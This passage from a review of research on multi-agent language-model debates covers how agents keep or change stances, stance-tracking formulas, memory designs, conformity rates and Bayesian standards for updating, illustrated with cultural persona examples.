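Qian compared the rating after a peer's real argument with the rating after filler text of about the same length. A lower rating after the argument than after the filler would reflect the argument's content and not just the additional text.

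| | Qwen3.8-27B | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of its option before stating an answer | 45.9% | 77.7% |
| Probability of that option after stating it | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| Change in probability after later pushback | +3.0 points | −1.3 points |
| Rating of its earlier statement, after filler | 6.74 | 6.97 |
| Rating of its earlier statement, after a peer's argument | 5.81 | 6.84 |

(The ratings come from exchanges in which both agents said they leaned toward disagreement.)

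The large rise happened between the question and the start of the debate, and later objections barely affected the probabilities. Qian attributes the rise to the agents having stated an answer. Some of it may have another cause, because the agents reasoned before stating their answers but had to give probabilities without reasoning. By the second reading, the prompt also contained a paragraph of the agent's own arguments. Asking an agent for a private answer may similarly entrench its view if the agent can see that answer later.

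Qwen's support for its reasons was less firm than its support for the option it chose. After pushback, its most likely rating of its earlier statement fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Inkling's most likely rating stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52 cases.

Counting changed options can therefore miss changes in a view or overstate them. In a debate about whether university matters more for boys than for girls, Inkling kept its answer, "completely disagree", but dropped its claim that a university education is a fundamental right. GPT-5.6 Terra first said that homosexuality was "not a moral issue", then switched to "morally acceptable" after Inkling pointed out how people ordinarily understand the survey question. Terra maintained throughout that the same moral standards apply to all couples, so it had changed its reading of the question more than its view.

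More forceful opposition barely increased how often agents changed their option. When Qian secretly instructed one agent to oppose its partner's conclusion, the partner leaned toward disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7% in the ordinary debates, but changed its option in 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%. Qian suggests that agents working from the same prompt and the same knowledge seldom have anything new to tell each other. Much the same applies to five national personas on one backbone model, unless the designer gives each one different information about its country.

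### Keeping the stance outside the model

A program can also keep track of an agent's position, so that the agent doesn't have to infer it from the conversation. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built a system that does this with a number S between −1 (full opposition to a proposition) and +1 (full support). When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate arguments for and against the proposition, and the system gives each one a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then calculates the new stance, and the agent receives an instruction to write its reply accordingly:

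L = Σ pᵢ × ln(1 + sᵢ × γᵢ)

S = 2/(1 + e^(−L)) − 1

For argument i, pᵢ is +1 if the argument supports the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, and sᵢ is the argument's strength. The weight γᵢ is the anchoring a for arguments the agent started with and the uptake u for arguments that came up later.

Suppose the proposition is that the woman should stay. The Indian agent starts with two arguments in favor and then reads four different arguments against, all with a strength of 0.8. The table uses the researchers' settings for a stubborn agent and an open-minded one.

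| Agent | Stance at the start | Stance after four opposing arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn (a = 0.8, u = 0.1) | +0.46 | +0.33 |
| Open-minded (a = 0.2, u = 0.4) | +0.15 | −0.39 |

As well as making an agent resistant, anchoring gives it a stronger initial opinion by multiplying the strength of the opening arguments. A designer who wants an agent to hold a mild view steadily would have to lower the uptake instead.

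The settings worked as intended in simulated debates on compulsory voting. GPT-4o-mini agents that began at about +0.93 ended at +0.81 with an uptake of 0.2 and at −0.49 with an uptake of 1. With uptake fixed at 0.4, raising the anchoring from 0.2 to 1 moved the final stance from −0.37 to +0.80. The agents' messages also closely matched their assigned stances, which had a correlation of 0.96 with another model's ratings of the text.

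The system could help a lone dissenter because it counts only the stronger of two nearly identical arguments on the same side. In a test, repeating a claim three or five times left the stance unchanged. If four agents all say that the woman's career matters, the Indian agent's stance should move only once. Four different arguments would still count four times, however, and Yang and colleagues ran only two-agent debates.

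A record doesn't preserve a view unless the designer chooses settings that do so. The researchers compared their system with agents that revised their own stance after each message, with or without a store of retrieved arguments. All the pairs started 1.5 points apart. After 15 rounds, they were 0.53 points apart with the stance record, 1.12 with self-revision, and 1.02 with self-revision and retrieved arguments. The pairs with the record therefore converged most, although their uptake was only 0.2. (Anchoring had no effect in this comparison because the system started from a fixed number.)

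A cultural view can be lost even when S stays perfectly stable. Yang and colleagues point out that two agents can have the same stance for different reasons. If the Indian agent first justified "stay" by duty to her parents and later by the cost of moving abroad, S might not change.

### Which kinds of memory researchers have compared

How agents store messages can matter as much as how long they keep them. Yang and colleagues compared storing each message whole with splitting it into separate reasons. Splitting brought the final positions 1.09 points closer together on a scale where the largest possible gap is 2. But it also gave the agents more entries to add up, an average of 6.34 per message instead of one. Keeping arguments from every earlier turn, instead of only the opponent's latest message, brought the positions closer by a further 0.17 points. Letting agents retrieve stored arguments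 when writing their replies made no clear difference.

These comparisons concern memory of arguments. Ni and Zou, like Kumaran and colleagues, varied whether an agent could see its own earlier answer, but that answer came without reasons. Qian's agents saw both their answers and their reasons throughout. None of these experiments compared a bare answer, an answer with its reasons, and a stance record in the same discussion. The reasons might help a cultural view most, since they would remind the Indian agent why its persona says "stay", but they would also give the other agents something specific to argue against.

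Any of these records can also preserve a mistake, as the conversation summaries may have done for Atif and colleagues' personas.

### Agents that hold on too firmly

Agents can also be so persistent that discussion accomplishes little. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* describes a group of five GPT-4o agents choosing between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Four preferred the certain option. The fifth, whose persona was comfortable with risk, preferred the gamble. After seven rounds of argument in which no one changed sides, the dissenter accepted the group's choice in the discussion but chose the gamble again in its private answer.

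The researchers selected this transcript as an example, and they encouraged persistence by prompting agents to stay in character and remain consistent with their past messages. If a designer gives the Indian agent the same instruction, it may well keep answering "stay", but the designer couldn't tell whether it did so because of the persona's values or because it was told to be consistent.

In a broader comparison, agents disagreed more than people on one task and less on two others. The researchers measured disagreement as the variance of final answers within a group, where 0 means complete agreement and a four-to-one split on a two-option question scores 0.2. On the choice about saving lives, groups of equals averaged 0.203 among agents and 0.130 among people. On the two other foreign-policy tasks, agents averaged 0.021 against 0.037 for people, and 0.013 against 0.042. The human figures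 are probably somewhat low, because people who thought their group was unanimous reported its decision instead of their own preference.

Agents may disagree little at the end of a discussion because they began with similar views, not because they persuaded each other. In one discussion about whether an adversary had deliberately sunk a ship, all five agents focused on the phrase "without further information" in the task and stayed cautious from start to finish. Agents can therefore be both too resistant to changing their answers and too similar to one another.

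On factual questions, agents that resist changing their answers can miss helpful corrections. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, agents with a wrong answer adopted a correct one from a peer in 33.1% of cases where one was available. Agents with a correct answer adopted a wrong one in about 24.4%, after an adjustment for how many peers supported the original answer. Attempts to discourage harmful switches without using the correct answers also prevented helpful switches, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

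### Telling a preserved view from a stubborn one

For factual questions with two options, Kumaran and colleagues had a standard for how much an agent should change. If c is the agent's confidence in its answer and r is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence as

c × (1 − r) / [c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × r]

An agent that is 80% confident in its answer should become 63% confident, and keep the answer, when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. An agent that starts at 60% should fall to 39% and switch. The models did not update their confidence this way. They gave much more weight to advice that opposed their answer than to advice that supported it, even though seeing their own answer made them reluctant to change it.

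The same formula shows why a cultural agent can be right to ignore a majority. If the Swedish agent's answer doesn't help predict what a person from India would say, r is 0.5 and the new confidence equals the old one. Three more answers of the same kind would add nothing, so an Indian agent can reasonably keep answering "stay" after seeing four bare answers of "go".

An agent would be stubborn if it also ignored facts that matter to its own values. A researcher could test this by showing the agent its first answer and running three versions of the next round. The table shows what different agents would do if their first answer was "stay".

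| Agent | Asked again with nothing new | Reads four bare answers of "go" | Learns that her parents live on her earnings and the job abroad pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled | Often changes | Often changes | Often changes |
| Conforming | Stay | Go | Stay or go |
| Stubborn | Stay | Stay | Stay, whatever the facts |
| Holding a view for reasons | Stay | Stay | May change to go |

One question would not be enough, because some people in India would still say "stay" after learning about the money. Over many questions, an agent that holds its view for reasons should change its answer more often when a new fact is relevant to those reasons than when it isn't. Its explanations should also connect the change to values it had already expressed.

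People often keep their opinions after a discussion, so an agent that does the same is not necessarily defective. Yang and colleagues applied their formula to 2,495 participants in online discussions in the United States, of whom 55% gave the same rating before and after. Across the whole sample, the formula predicted final opinions only slightly better than assuming that nobody changed, with a typical error of 0.466 instead of 0.489 on the scale from −1 to +1. Its advantage was much larger for people who had moved toward the arguments they read (0.395 instead of 0.718), but identifying those people required knowing their final opinions.

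A cultural version of the test would need its own human comparison, in which people from the country concerned say which new facts would change their answers, because a model's prediction about what should persuade an Indian family may be as stereotyped as the persona it is meant to check.
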